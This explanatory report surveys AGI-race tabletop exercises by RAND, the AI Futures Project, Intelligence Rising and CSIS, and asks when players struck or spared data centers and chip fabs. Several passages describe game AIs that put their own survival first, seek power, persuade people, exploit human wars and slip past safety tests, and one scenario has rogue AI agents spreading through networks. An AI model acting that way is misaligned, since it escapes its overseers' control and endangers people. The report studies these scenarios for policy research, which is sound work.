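# Physical attacks on data centers and chip plants in simulated AGI crises

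## How the exercises work and what a strike would hit

Players in tabletop exercises about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, sometimes attack the data centers or chip plants that a rival's AI depends on. In 2026, a player described a role-play by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which non-nuclear missiles hit data centers and destroyed much of the world's computing capacity for training and running AI.

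A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion or role-play in which people decide how governments, companies or other actors respond to an invented crisis. A facilitator presents the situation, the players say what they would do, and in most formats the facilitator then decides what happens as a result. Defense planners have long used the method. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places it between a "decision game", which takes an hour or two and mostly asks people to answer questions about a prompt, and a full-scale wargame, which runs for days and can take a year to prepare.

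### Who plays, and whether they can order an attack

Most of the evidence on attacks against compute comes from three formats, which differ a lot in what players can do.

RAND, the American policy research organization, uses an exercise format it calls "Day After". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Nobody has to prepare. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players debate courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, then make a recommendation to the president. The scenario then moves forward in time (here, by a week), the situation usually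 gets worse, and the players repeat the process. The session takes two hours.

The players are current and former officials, along with analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the mix varies a lot. One of the four Robot Insurgency runs had twelve analysts and two people from government. Another had eleven current or former officials and no analysts. Of the three, RAND comes closest to using players who have held the jobs they play.

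These players can recommend an attack, but they never see one carried out. RAND's team writes both turns in advance, so the second doesn't depend on what the group advised in the first. The format is therefore a good record of what experienced people would tell a president, but not of what their advice would lead to. In the classification that Gruetzemacher and colleagues use, it looks more like a decision game than like the other two formats.

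*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the RAND scenario closest to a race. Over six runs, participants first learned of a $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then of an American company that said it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. The scenario did not define AGI, and how quickly and forcefully participants wanted to act depended partly on their own definitions.

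RAND publishes an after-action report for each scenario, which merges the notes from several runs into lists of disputed issues, missing capabilities and plans that participants wished they had. A reader may learn that a point came up in two of four runs, but not who made it. The published reports also cover far fewer runs than have been played. When the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND now refers to hundreds of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. The Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency reports cover ten runs between them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more, but that scenario concerns an AI-designed virus and has little to do with compute.

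The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that is much closer to a game. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits eight to 14 people, and the team had run it more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Each player plays a different actor. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* with roles for the US government, the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company (as separate roles), China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Turns last about half an hour and cover one to three months of simulated time.

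The AI is a player with its own goals, which its human opponents may not know. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. A dice roll determined that his AI was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

Players in this format can order an attack and must then deal with its consequences. The facilitator, who plays "Reality", rules on contested moves and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. In the version on the project's page, play opens in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The designers chose that moment partly because they expect major governments to consider extreme moves from then on. A player who orders a missile strike in hour three is therefore doing roughly what the designers thought someone might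 do, which limits what can be inferred from the choice.

Little public information exists about these games. The project describes in a few sentences how they tend to go, and players have written about single sessions, sometimes under the Chatham House Rule, which stops them from saying who played whom. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a LessWrong forum post, asked the team to release the rules of the exercise, which suggests they were not public at the time.

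Intelligence Rising, which grew out of work by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, has the most formal rules of the three exercises. Four teams play two states and two technology companies, typically the United States, China, an American firm such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Most games have eight to 12 players. A session lasts about four hours according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), or four to five according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

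Each turn represents two years. In the designers' first version, each team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances unlock which others. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves everything at once. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Whether an action succeeds depends on these scores, the facilitator's judgment and often a die roll. Any team can therefore attempt an attack by using one of its two actions.

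The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Its two forms are a broad set of AI services and AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, a narrower sense than usual.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a peer-reviewed article on this format, covering 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because it comes from the pooled memories of three facilitators who had also helped design the game. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the article says that a trailing side attacked the leader in "quite a few games" without giving a count. Most of the players were students, trainees, researchers, or staff of AI companies and think tanks. The article does not list serving officials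 as a category.

### Stock and flow of compute

Attacks target chips because they are easier to destroy from a distance than the researchers, data, ideas and trained models that an AI project also needs. Researchers can move, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, so its owner can keep spares in several places. Chips are housed in fixed buildings, and replacing them takes a factory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see compute as a dominant factor in who holds power over AI. They say it became so contentious in most of their games that they added a new rule to model it after a participant asked for one.

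An attacker can target either the stock of working chips, which is in data centers, or the supply of new ones, which comes from chip plants, called fabs, and the packaging plants that finish their chips. If S is the stock today and F is what the plants add each month, the stock after t months is roughly S + Ft, ignoring wear and improvements in chip design. A strike on data centers immediately reduces S but not F. After a strike on fabs, which reduces only F, the rival's AI runs just as well the next morning, and the loss grows month by month.

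Bombing data centers also makes the surviving fabs more valuable to both sides. One month of production equals F/S of the existing stock. If an attack destroys a fraction d of that stock, the same production equals F/((1 − d)S) of what remains. In an invented case where the stock equals 20 months of output, each month adds 5 percent. Destroying three quarters of that stock raises this to 20 percent. Something like this happened in the AI Futures game with the missiles, where Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, mattered far more once the data centers were gone.

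The supply of chips also depends on very few plants. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Engineers can raise the share of usable chips only by running a process and learning from it, which favors whichever company already makes the most. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads in this and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. Packaging is a second bottleneck, because an AI processor is of little use until a plant has joined it to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does much of that work too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted few fabs outside Taiwan that could make up for lost Taiwanese production, and expected TSMC's American site to have much less capacity than the Taiwanese ones.

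### Sabotage and kinetic strikes

Sabotage of a rival's AI project is covert or deniable interference, by cyber means or through insiders, that stops short of open armed attack. A kinetic strike destroys by physical force, with missiles, drones or bombs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same distinction. It examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. It treats cyberattacks on data centers as one step and kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure as a further one.

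Sabotage can destroy equipment, as a kinetic strike can. Stuxnet, a computer worm used for sabotage, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. A kinetic strike differs mainly in that the victim knows it has come under armed attack, its public probably knows too, and people may be dead. Some moves, such as blockading Taiwan or seizing its fabs, are neither sabotage nor strikes. They cut off the flow of chips without necessarily breaking anything, and an army that holds the fabs may even get them running for its own side.

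Players seem to distinguish cyberattacks from physical attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, using cyber power appeared to break fewer norms than using hard power. The AI Futures Project says that its games always include cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases a world war. Counting all of these as "attacks on AI projects" would make physical attacks look more common than they are.

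### What an exercise can show

Discussions of this subject often cite exercises alongside written scenarios and formal models, and the three are easy to confuse. In a written scenario, the authors choose every move, so whether a missile strike occurs reflects their judgment of what is plausible. *AI 2027* is a written scenario. Four members of the AI Futures Project wrote its content, drawing on more than a dozen exercises, but no opposing player could change the story.

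A model replaces the players with assumptions and equations. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by treating the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Mutual sabotage is then the equilibrium, even though cooperation yields the most economic growth. The result is only as good as the payoffs the author chose, but readers can inspect and change those payoffs, which they can't do with the mood among players in a live exercise.

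An exercise adds people who have to make a choice and defend it to others in the room. This brings out their reasons. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, for instance, what participants wanted to do about a huge cyberattack depended on whom they blamed for it. Exercises also bring out options that the designers may not have listed, and they produce surprises. In Intelligence Rising, no team ever held back its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety and facilitators offered the choice to delay in almost every game.

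The exercises cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is in the real world. If players had bombed data centers in ten of 40 games, that result would estimate the chance of an attack given the opening scenario, the rules and that sort of player. Estimating the real-world chance would also require knowing how likely the opening scenario is and how closely the players resemble the people who would really decide, and more games of the same kind would help with neither. Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness, not prediction. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than their own median forecast because they wanted players to feel how quickly things might move. Progress since then has been closer to the game's pace than to the forecast.

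The casting is also a weak point, particularly for decisions made in Beijing. Intelligence Rising drew its players mainly from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators noticed that many were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. They also doubted that being comfortable in a role meant playing it accurately, since even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

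## Games in which players attacked data centers or fabs

Only one public account of a race-to-AGI exercise appears to describe missiles hitting data centers, and it does so in a single sentence. The other accounts describe cyberattacks, wars with unspecified targets, and several games in which China captured Taiwan's fabs.

### The "Optimal China" game

The missile strike took place in an AI Futures Project game that used a scenario called "Optimal China". One of the players posted an account of it the same day, in 2026. China's government in the scenario was competent and very worried about AI. It would not accept American dominance of AI or the risk that people would lose control of the technology. The people playing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as they expected those groups to act in real life. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a set that included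 good goals, bad ones and mixtures. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

China was poorly placed to push for a treaty to pause AI. The United States had more compute and international influence, and China had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that cared little about the risk of an AI takeover. In a power struggle inside an American AI company, it also became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the AI's standing instructions.

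The player writes only that the missile strike came "at one point during the game" and doesn't connect it to China's weak bargaining position. The player also doesn't say who fired, whose data centers the missiles hit, what the attacker hoped to achieve or whether anyone hit back. The player cites the Chatham House Rule as the reason for not saying who played or in what role, but that rule protects people, and naming the country that fired would not obviously have broken it. The player probably left out these details because the strike wasn't the intended subject of the post, most of which concerns bargaining power and how persuasive the AIs were.

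In the replies to the post, one of the organizers said that China had been less bold than it could have been, and wanted to see whether it could win another time by pushing harder for a deal early on. This is weak evidence that China didn't bomb American data centers, since the remark would be slightly odd if it had. But it doesn't settle who fired, because China could have been timid in negotiations and still attacked late in the game.

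The same organizer said that the AIs running in OpenAI's data centers made up 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start of the game and a bit more than 50 percent at one point, and that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. With compute so concentrated, an attacker could destroy much of it by hitting a few owners' sites.

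The strike might explain why OpenAI's share of the world's compute rose from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose OpenAI lost no chips and everyone else lost three quarters of theirs. Of every 100 chips in the world, OpenAI would still have its 20 and the others would have 20 of their original 80, so OpenAI's share would be half. The world would have lost 60 percent of its compute, which fits "much of" the stock. But OpenAI could also have reached that share by building faster or taking over other companies' chips, and the organizer doesn't mention the missiles when giving the figures.

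The strike made Taiwan's chip plants more valuable. The player pointed out that the plants could also become more valuable without any attack, for example if a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and made existing chips much less useful. It is unclear from the account whether anyone in the game then targeted Taiwan. One reader replied that Taiwan's capture looks likely and would matter a lot, except perhaps if AI improved its own software extremely fast.

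The AIs won the game easily, even though the strike destroyed much of the world's compute. They sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehavior. The AIs were very persuasive and used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals, so a war between humans may have helped them. The account doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the strike slowed the AIs' victory or sped it up.

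The same player had earlier played a game with a scenario similar to "Plan A". In that game, the American government was unusually worried and competent, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily, and the account mentions no attack on compute.

The player attributes the difference to what each side could do if talks failed. In the "Plan A" game, the United States could fall back on winning the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China stood to gain from almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", the weaker side asked for a pause, and the stronger side had little reason to agree.

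The two games fit the idea that attacks on compute are more likely when the country that wants to stop the race has nothing to offer in return. But there was only one game of each kind, and the AI's goals were drawn at random. The games also fit the idea only if China was the attacker, which nobody has confirmed.

### Covert action and late attacks in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not describe any strike on an identifiable data center or fab in Intelligence Rising, despite covering 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

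Accounts of the games describe a great deal of covert action. Early in games, teams used cyber power to steal and sabotage research. They also used older methods; in one example, the Chinese government bribes Chinese citizens who work at Western AI companies to hand over secrets. In the article's 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of trained models or research secrets among the most common events across all the games. Players who had not secured their systems often found out only near the end that a rival had their work.

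Cyber power became more important as the games went on. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI while the other led in cyber power and could steal technology it had failed to build. These thefts sometimes succeeded even after companies and states had spent an action on pooling their defenses, because the result still depended on a die roll. Occasionally a cyber advantage was so large that it ended the game before anyone had built radically transformative AI, the top of the game's technology tree.

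A missile can only deny a rival the technology, while a successful hack can also give it to the attacker. Hacking also appeared to break fewer norms than bombing.

The closest the article comes to a pattern of strikes is a cluster that the facilitators labeled "bad losers", in which the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. This happened in "quite a few games", and both blocs did it, China with Tencent and the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. But the facilitators' example is a cyber operation, in which China and Tencent learn what Alphabet is working on and try to halt the research or put themselves in a position to steal it.

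The preprint's executive summary describes the same cluster differently, with the loser of the race using "military actions" to prevent the winner from deploying its AI. The table behind the summary shows that players fairly often made late attacks of some kind, by means that included hard power and sabotage. How many attacks used each is unknown, so the table doesn't establish that physical attacks were common, though the summary gives that impression.

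Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss physical force most explicitly in a footnote to the published article. They write that when leading companies in one country neglect safety, an opposing state may resort to a kinetic attack, either because it views AI safety differently or because its worries about national security outweigh its worries about safety. In the games, China did this more often than the United States, particularly when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were ignoring or minimizing safety. The researchers don't say what the attackers hit, which could have been data centers, military bases or company offices.

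The other motive was fear of domination. The facilitators expect a runner-up to feel justified in attacking when no treaty guarantees other states' autonomy, because the leader's AI then looks like a threat to their existence. They had frequently seen strong safety work make no difference because the trailing state started a conflict to keep its adversary's power and values from becoming permanent. This motive applies even if the leader's AI is perfectly safe, and may then be stronger, because a safe AI does what the leader wants.

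Agreements did not reliably prevent these attacks. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Usually at least one team with large AI resources cheated. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. But according to the preprint, pausing before anyone reached the top of the technology tree often led to better outcomes, though the facilitators thought such caution "perhaps less realistic". The "Plan A" game would fit this pattern.

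The games provide little evidence of how well the attacks worked, because so many came at the end. After an attack on the last turn, the damaged side has no turn left to rebuild.

The facilitators concluded that war never improved the endgame. It reduced data center capacity and the supply of AI researchers, led to the loss of safety research, and gave teams a strong reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't connect military action with damage to data centers anywhere else, and they don't say how the damage happened. A player may have targeted the data centers, or a facilitator may have decided that a large war would destroy some of them.

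The record is good evidence that cyberattacks were a standard move, but the absence of specific strikes is probably only weak evidence that players rarely bombed data centers. The game measures a team's ability to do AI research with a single score that covers researchers, data and compute. If a player bombed a data center, the facilitator could lower that score, and the scoring would not distinguish the result from a rival hiring away the best scientists. The facilitators were also looking for patterns that recurred over many games, so they could easily have left out a strike that happened once or twice.

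### Fabs that changed hands

In around a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's fabs. The article doesn't give the number of games in this recent group, so the number of invasions can't be calculated.

American and other Western AI companies then had to rely on fabs outside Taiwan, which set them back significantly. In some games China also restarted production and added the chips to its own supply. An invader who bombed the fabs would give up that gain. The article reports no game in which either side blew up the fabs to keep them from the other.

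China could also impose a blockade. In one example, the blockade stops Taiwan's chip exports and slows research at the American companies. The United States responds in a way that makes the world less stable, but the two sides contain the escalation. Teams also considered or carried out naval blockades of China.

The facilitators concluded that disrupting the chip supply slows AI progress without stopping it, and that hard power used before the endgame was important but generally not a "game changer". This is compatible with the significant setback to Western companies, because losing the fabs leaves every existing data center running. A company that was ahead could be delayed and still finish first.

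The AI Futures Project doesn't say whether the fabs survived the invasions of Taiwan in its games, who ran the fabs afterward, or how much the AI race slowed.

### Wars without targets

A war between the United States and China need not involve attacks on compute, and two other games show how hard it is to tell from a short account whether such attacks occurred.

The game designer D. Scott Phoenix tested The Endgame, a three-round game, with about 40 players in Berkeley, California. Teams of about three played AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post by a participant who is also a game designer, reports that the United States and China went to war early, but doesn't explain what started the war, what either side attacked or how it ended. It also describes how the team playing the public grumbled for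 two rounds and then attempted some sort of coup against the American government. That conflict was unresolved when the game ended.

The Endgame did not track missiles, money or chips. Players declared their actions and Phoenix decided the results. If a team had announced a strike on a data center, no inventory would have shown how much compute it destroyed. The participant planned a successor with resources such as compute and chip production, but wanted to keep combat abstract and thought that modeling stocks of cruise missiles would be a mistake. The participant also doubted that TSMC would be much fun to play in a future design, since its goals would be to make chips, perhaps expand abroad, and "not get blown up by China". The post does not report anyone destroying TSMC in the test.

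*AGI Animals Wargame*, by the nonprofit Sentient Futures, describes a game in which the AI race came close to a world war, with no reported strike on compute. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw and played four rounds over three hours, using an adapted version of the AI Futures Project's exercise. The story began in January 2029, and American companies announced AGI after round two.

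In this game, countries fought over compute through trade. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China responded by making more of its own chips and signing a deal with the European Union for components. The parties agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food for a war, and by the last turn countries had committed to blocs and were showing signs of mobilizing. One player, a donor to animal causes, went rogue and tried to assassinate the American president.

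The fairly detailed list of events in that game doesn't mention a data center strike. A strike would have been a major event, so there probably wasn't one. This doesn't mean the players rejected the idea, since they had come to test strategies for helping animals, and the game stopped just as the war seemed about to start. The organizers had run two earlier games, one with the original AI Futures scenario, and they report that all the runs ended in escalation between the United States and China.

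### Why nobody can count the strikes

The table sets out the cases, including two in which no one seems to have attacked compute.

| Game | What came before | Who attacked what | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimal China" | China had little leverage to win a pause; events just before the strike not given | Unnamed attacker destroyed data centers with non-nuclear missiles | Not given | Taiwan's chip output mattered more; the AIs won |
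| Game similar to "Plan A" | American-led agreement to pause AI | No attack reported | None | The humans won |
| Intelligence Rising, late attacks | Rival close to the most advanced AI | Trailing bloc attacked the leader by cyber or military means; physical targets not given | Fear of domination; rival's neglect of safety | Wars reduced data center capacity and led to rushed deployment |
| Intelligence Rising, Taiwan | Competition for compute | China captured TSMC's fabs | Control of compute | Western companies lost chips; China sometimes restarted production |
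| The Endgame | Not given | The United States and China went to war; targets not given | Not given | Not given |
| Animal welfare game | Chip export controls and a failed pause | No attack on compute reported | None | Mobilization for a world war |

These rows can't be added up to give a rate, because some describe one game and others describe a pattern from an unknown number of games. More importantly, nobody outside the teams that run the exercises knows what happened in most sessions.

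More than 30 AI Futures games have been played, but most have no public account, so the one known missile strike doesn't show how often strikes happen. A rate of about 3 percent would be right only if none of the other games had a strike.

Dividing by the number of published accounts is no better, because players might prefer to write about dramatic games. In an invented example, players have written up three games out of 30, and one of the three had a strike. If they chose the games at random, the best guess is that ten of the 30 had strikes. But if they favored dramatic games, perhaps only three of the 30 had strikes, and players wrote up one of those and two of the other 27. The true rate would then be 10 percent, not 33. Collecting a few more volunteered accounts wouldn't remove this problem.

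A published account may leave out a strike, because people write about what they learned and a strike may not have taught them much. The player in "Optimal China" mentioned the missiles as background to a point about Taiwan, and might have dropped them from a slightly shorter post. Adler wrote about what it was like to play an AI that puts its own survival first, which didn't require a full list of the buildings bombed.

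If two players anonymously describe a strike and neither gives the date or the roles, a reader can't be sure whether there was one strike or two. No one can check an account with the person who ordered the attack, either, and that person may have had a reason the other players never heard. The rules of Intelligence Rising include secret actions, so even the people in the room may know only part of what happened.

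RAND's sessions don't help with the count, because they end in a recommendation to the president and no attack takes place.

Intelligence Rising comes closest to having usable data. Its facilitators use a form to rate how prominent each of eleven themes was in a game, including military actions or threats. But most of the games have no completed form, and the article excludes games that used a set of policy rules introduced in 2023. The facilitators also regularly compared notes, so their three recollections are not independent. Publishing the ratings from the 17 completed forms would show how often military action was prominent in those games. The written narratives on the same forms would be needed to determine whether anyone had targeted a data center.

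## Reasons officials gave for going further or holding back

The player who described the missile strike on data centers didn't say why anyone ordered it. RAND's "Day After" exercises record participants' reasons, but no strike could follow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published transcript excerpts from three similar games about cyberattacks.

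RAND's Two Moonshots scenario involves a race to AGI, but not all of these exercises do. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the opponent turns out to be AI agents that nobody controls, and the CSIS games include no advanced AI. Participants in each still face much the same decision about whether to advise using force when they have poor information.

### A lead that would last

Two Moonshots presented participants with China's 12-month AGI program and then an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Predd and colleagues found that an important factor was whether a participant thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This affected how seriously participants took options that might help American AI but could destabilize relations with China, including in a crisis.

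A simple inequality summarizes the reasoning that participants gave in words. A hostile act looks worthwhile if qL > C, where q is how much the act lowers the chance of coming second, L is the harm from coming second, and C is the expected harm from the act, mostly from the risk of war. With invented values of q = 0.2 and C = 20, an adviser who thinks China's lead would soon fade might set the harm to the United States at L = 10. The act's expected benefit is then 2, which is less than C, so it isn't worth the risk. An adviser who thinks the lead would be permanent might set L at 500, which raises the expected benefit to 100 and makes the act look worthwhile. China's actions are the same in both cases, so the conclusions differ only because the advisers hold different theories of AGI.

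Participants who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If the race will be over in weeks, slow remedies such as building power stations or negotiating a treaty can't help much, so there are fewer alternatives to a hostile act. Agencies use the usual procedures to question the intelligence and raise objections, so a president who bypassed them to save time would probably hear fewer reasons to wait.

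Among other participants, those who emphasized the danger of AI to humanity were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing, while those who played it down wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's. In the inequality, L is smaller for an adviser who thinks that hurried AGI could be disastrous whoever builds it, because that adviser sees less difference between coming first and coming second.

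This seems to conflict with Intelligence Rising, where a rival's neglect of safety was sometimes a motive for attack. Bargaining power may explain the difference, as it may in the two AI Futures games. RAND's participants had something to trade because they were advising a country whose own company said it had reached AGI. According to Axios, the designers of Intelligence Rising have grown more concerned about attacks by governments that are falling behind.

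It is unclear how far the hawks in Two Moonshots wanted to go. The measures participants often advocated were domestic, such as capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. The key takeaways don't mention an attack on Chinese data centers. "Actions to counter China's AI progress" could mean tighter export controls on chips, and it would be a stretch to interpret the phrase as including missile strikes.

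Participants also doubted whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company's claim to have reached AGI was true. A company asking for government help has an obvious reason to make that claim. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, which suggests that nobody in the room could tell, even though the more dangerous options depended on the answer.

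Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, bears more directly on attacking a rival's AI. Over six runs, participants favored acquiring or disrupting a Chinese AI model. This is evidence of support for theft and sabotage, but not necessarily for a kinetic strike, because an attacker can disrupt a model without damaging chips, by corrupting its files or cutting off its users.

### Knowing whom to blame

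RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The participant table in the report by Smith and colleagues adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials. Most of the officials played in the same session, so the views from the other three are mostly those of analysts.

The crisis begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and in the first turn nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, the attack was an act of war and called for an assertive response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They said they might need a broad international coalition if terrorists had done it, and would want China to join. If a rogue AI had done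 it, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread.

The United States can't easily mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. Punishing China for something a rogue AI had done would waste the response and alienate the government whose help mattered most. In all four runs, participants wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

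Doubt about who had attacked was a reason to wait, but participants in every run also worried about further attacks in the coming days. They said that not knowing whether more were on the way would push them toward aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

The CSIS games had the same tension. Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, describes three games, each played once, in which experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks took cabinet-level roles. Thirty people answered the closing question, "Are we at war?" The games differed as follows:

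| Suspected attacker | Cyberattack and setting | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | "Yes, we are at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout in US cities; new offensive looming in Ukraine | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago; blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam; renewed regional fighting | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

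In the Russia game, one security company was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, and another suspected activist hackers, possibly in Romania. The National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some participants wanted to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating anyway, because a delay might invite another attack. Others thought they couldn't ask allies to support the use of force without better proof.

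Attribution was also weak in the China game, but this held participants back less. China was already blockading Taiwan, and the American military was mobilizing. The six people who thought the United States was at war with Russia also seemed willing to accept a low-confidence judgment, partly because of Russia's renewed hostility toward Ukraine. Participants apparently demanded less proof when the suspect was doing something else they saw as aggression. If an AGI crisis coincided with a confrontation over Taiwan, a government might be quick to blame China for an unexplained failure at an American data center.

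A preventive attack on a rival's AI project raises a different problem, because it isn't a response to an earlier attack. The attacker knows whose data center it is, but needs to know how capable the AI inside is and how soon it will improve. This is closer to what participants in Two Moonshots wanted to find out.

The RAND and CSIS groups differed on whether intent mattered. RAND's participants wanted to be able to tell whether an AI-driven cyberattack was an accident, because that would affect their response. When the CSIS researchers raised the subject, most participants in all three games said that intent didn't matter. One player in the Iran game cared only about changing Iran's calculation of risk. The difference may be partly because an accident is more plausible when the suspect is an AI agent than when hackers have opened a dam.

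### Isolating a data center and attacking one

Participants in Robot Insurgency looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the cyberattack, which they called "no-regret" options. The options were to isolate data centers that might be compromised, strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

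Isolating a data center means cutting its connections so that whatever is running inside can't reach other machines. If the suspicion proves wrong, the owner can reconnect it and will have lost some business but no chips. A government can also do this on its own territory without attacking anyone. Bombing a rival's data center is an irreversible act of war, and it would be a terrible mistake if the rival turned out to be another victim. Support for isolation in these exercises is therefore very weak evidence of support for a strike.

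Even isolation looked difficult to participants, who questioned in all four runs whether the United States could shut down large numbers of connected machines. They asked which infrastructure to unplug first, and some suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the software could no longer be trusted. The government would depend on the private companies that make and operate the equipment, some of them abroad.

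In the second turn, the group learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's digital systems. Participants in every run now wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a particular infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can burn out electronics over a wide area. Using such a weapon would amount to a physical attack on compute, though participants raised the idea while brainstorming and did not recommend it. The enemy was an AI with no territory or government behind it, but the machines would still belong to somebody. If they were in China, Beijing might see a strike on them as an attack on China.

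In two runs, participants discussed whether civilians should help by destroying systems that might be dangerous. Some were in favor, but others objected that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Some participants in every run also thought that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted plans to keep AI research going during an attack. That view gives officials a reason to spare data centers, at least friendly ones.

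### Deaths and proportion

Participants in the CSIS games called for strikes when thousands of Americans had been killed in the scenario. In the Iran game they proposed military action immediately, and one said that "nothing less than a kinetic strike will do". Their written recommendations included attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, its Revolutionary Guard and "all cyber facilities". Another recommendation combined physical force against Iran's cyber capability with cyber retaliation. These are the clearest calls in any of the RAND or CSIS exercises for physically destroying an opponent's digital infrastructure. Participants made them in response to mass killing, to punish and disarm a hostile state rather than to slow its AI research.

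The deaths in the Russia game had much less effect, partly because they were indirect. A blackout in February had left people without heat and hospitals without full power. The participant playing the treasury secretary thought that a real act of war, unlike this attack, would involve loss of life. When the chief of staff pointed out that people had died, the treasury secretary dismissed the deaths as indirect. The CIA director then objected that a blockade is an act of war even if it kills nobody. Harding assumes that policymakers would have had no such doubts about a Russian, Chinese or Iranian bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago. That is plausible, but no group in the games had to respond to a bomb.

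Participants generally wanted a proportional response but had trouble saying what one would be. In the Russia game, they thought attacking Russia's power grid might achieve little, since Russians were more used to outages. The people playing cyber officials said suitable cyber weapons weren't ready and would probably take weeks to prepare. Economic pressure wasn't a good substitute, because Russia and Iran were already heavily sanctioned and sanctions on China would also hurt the United States.

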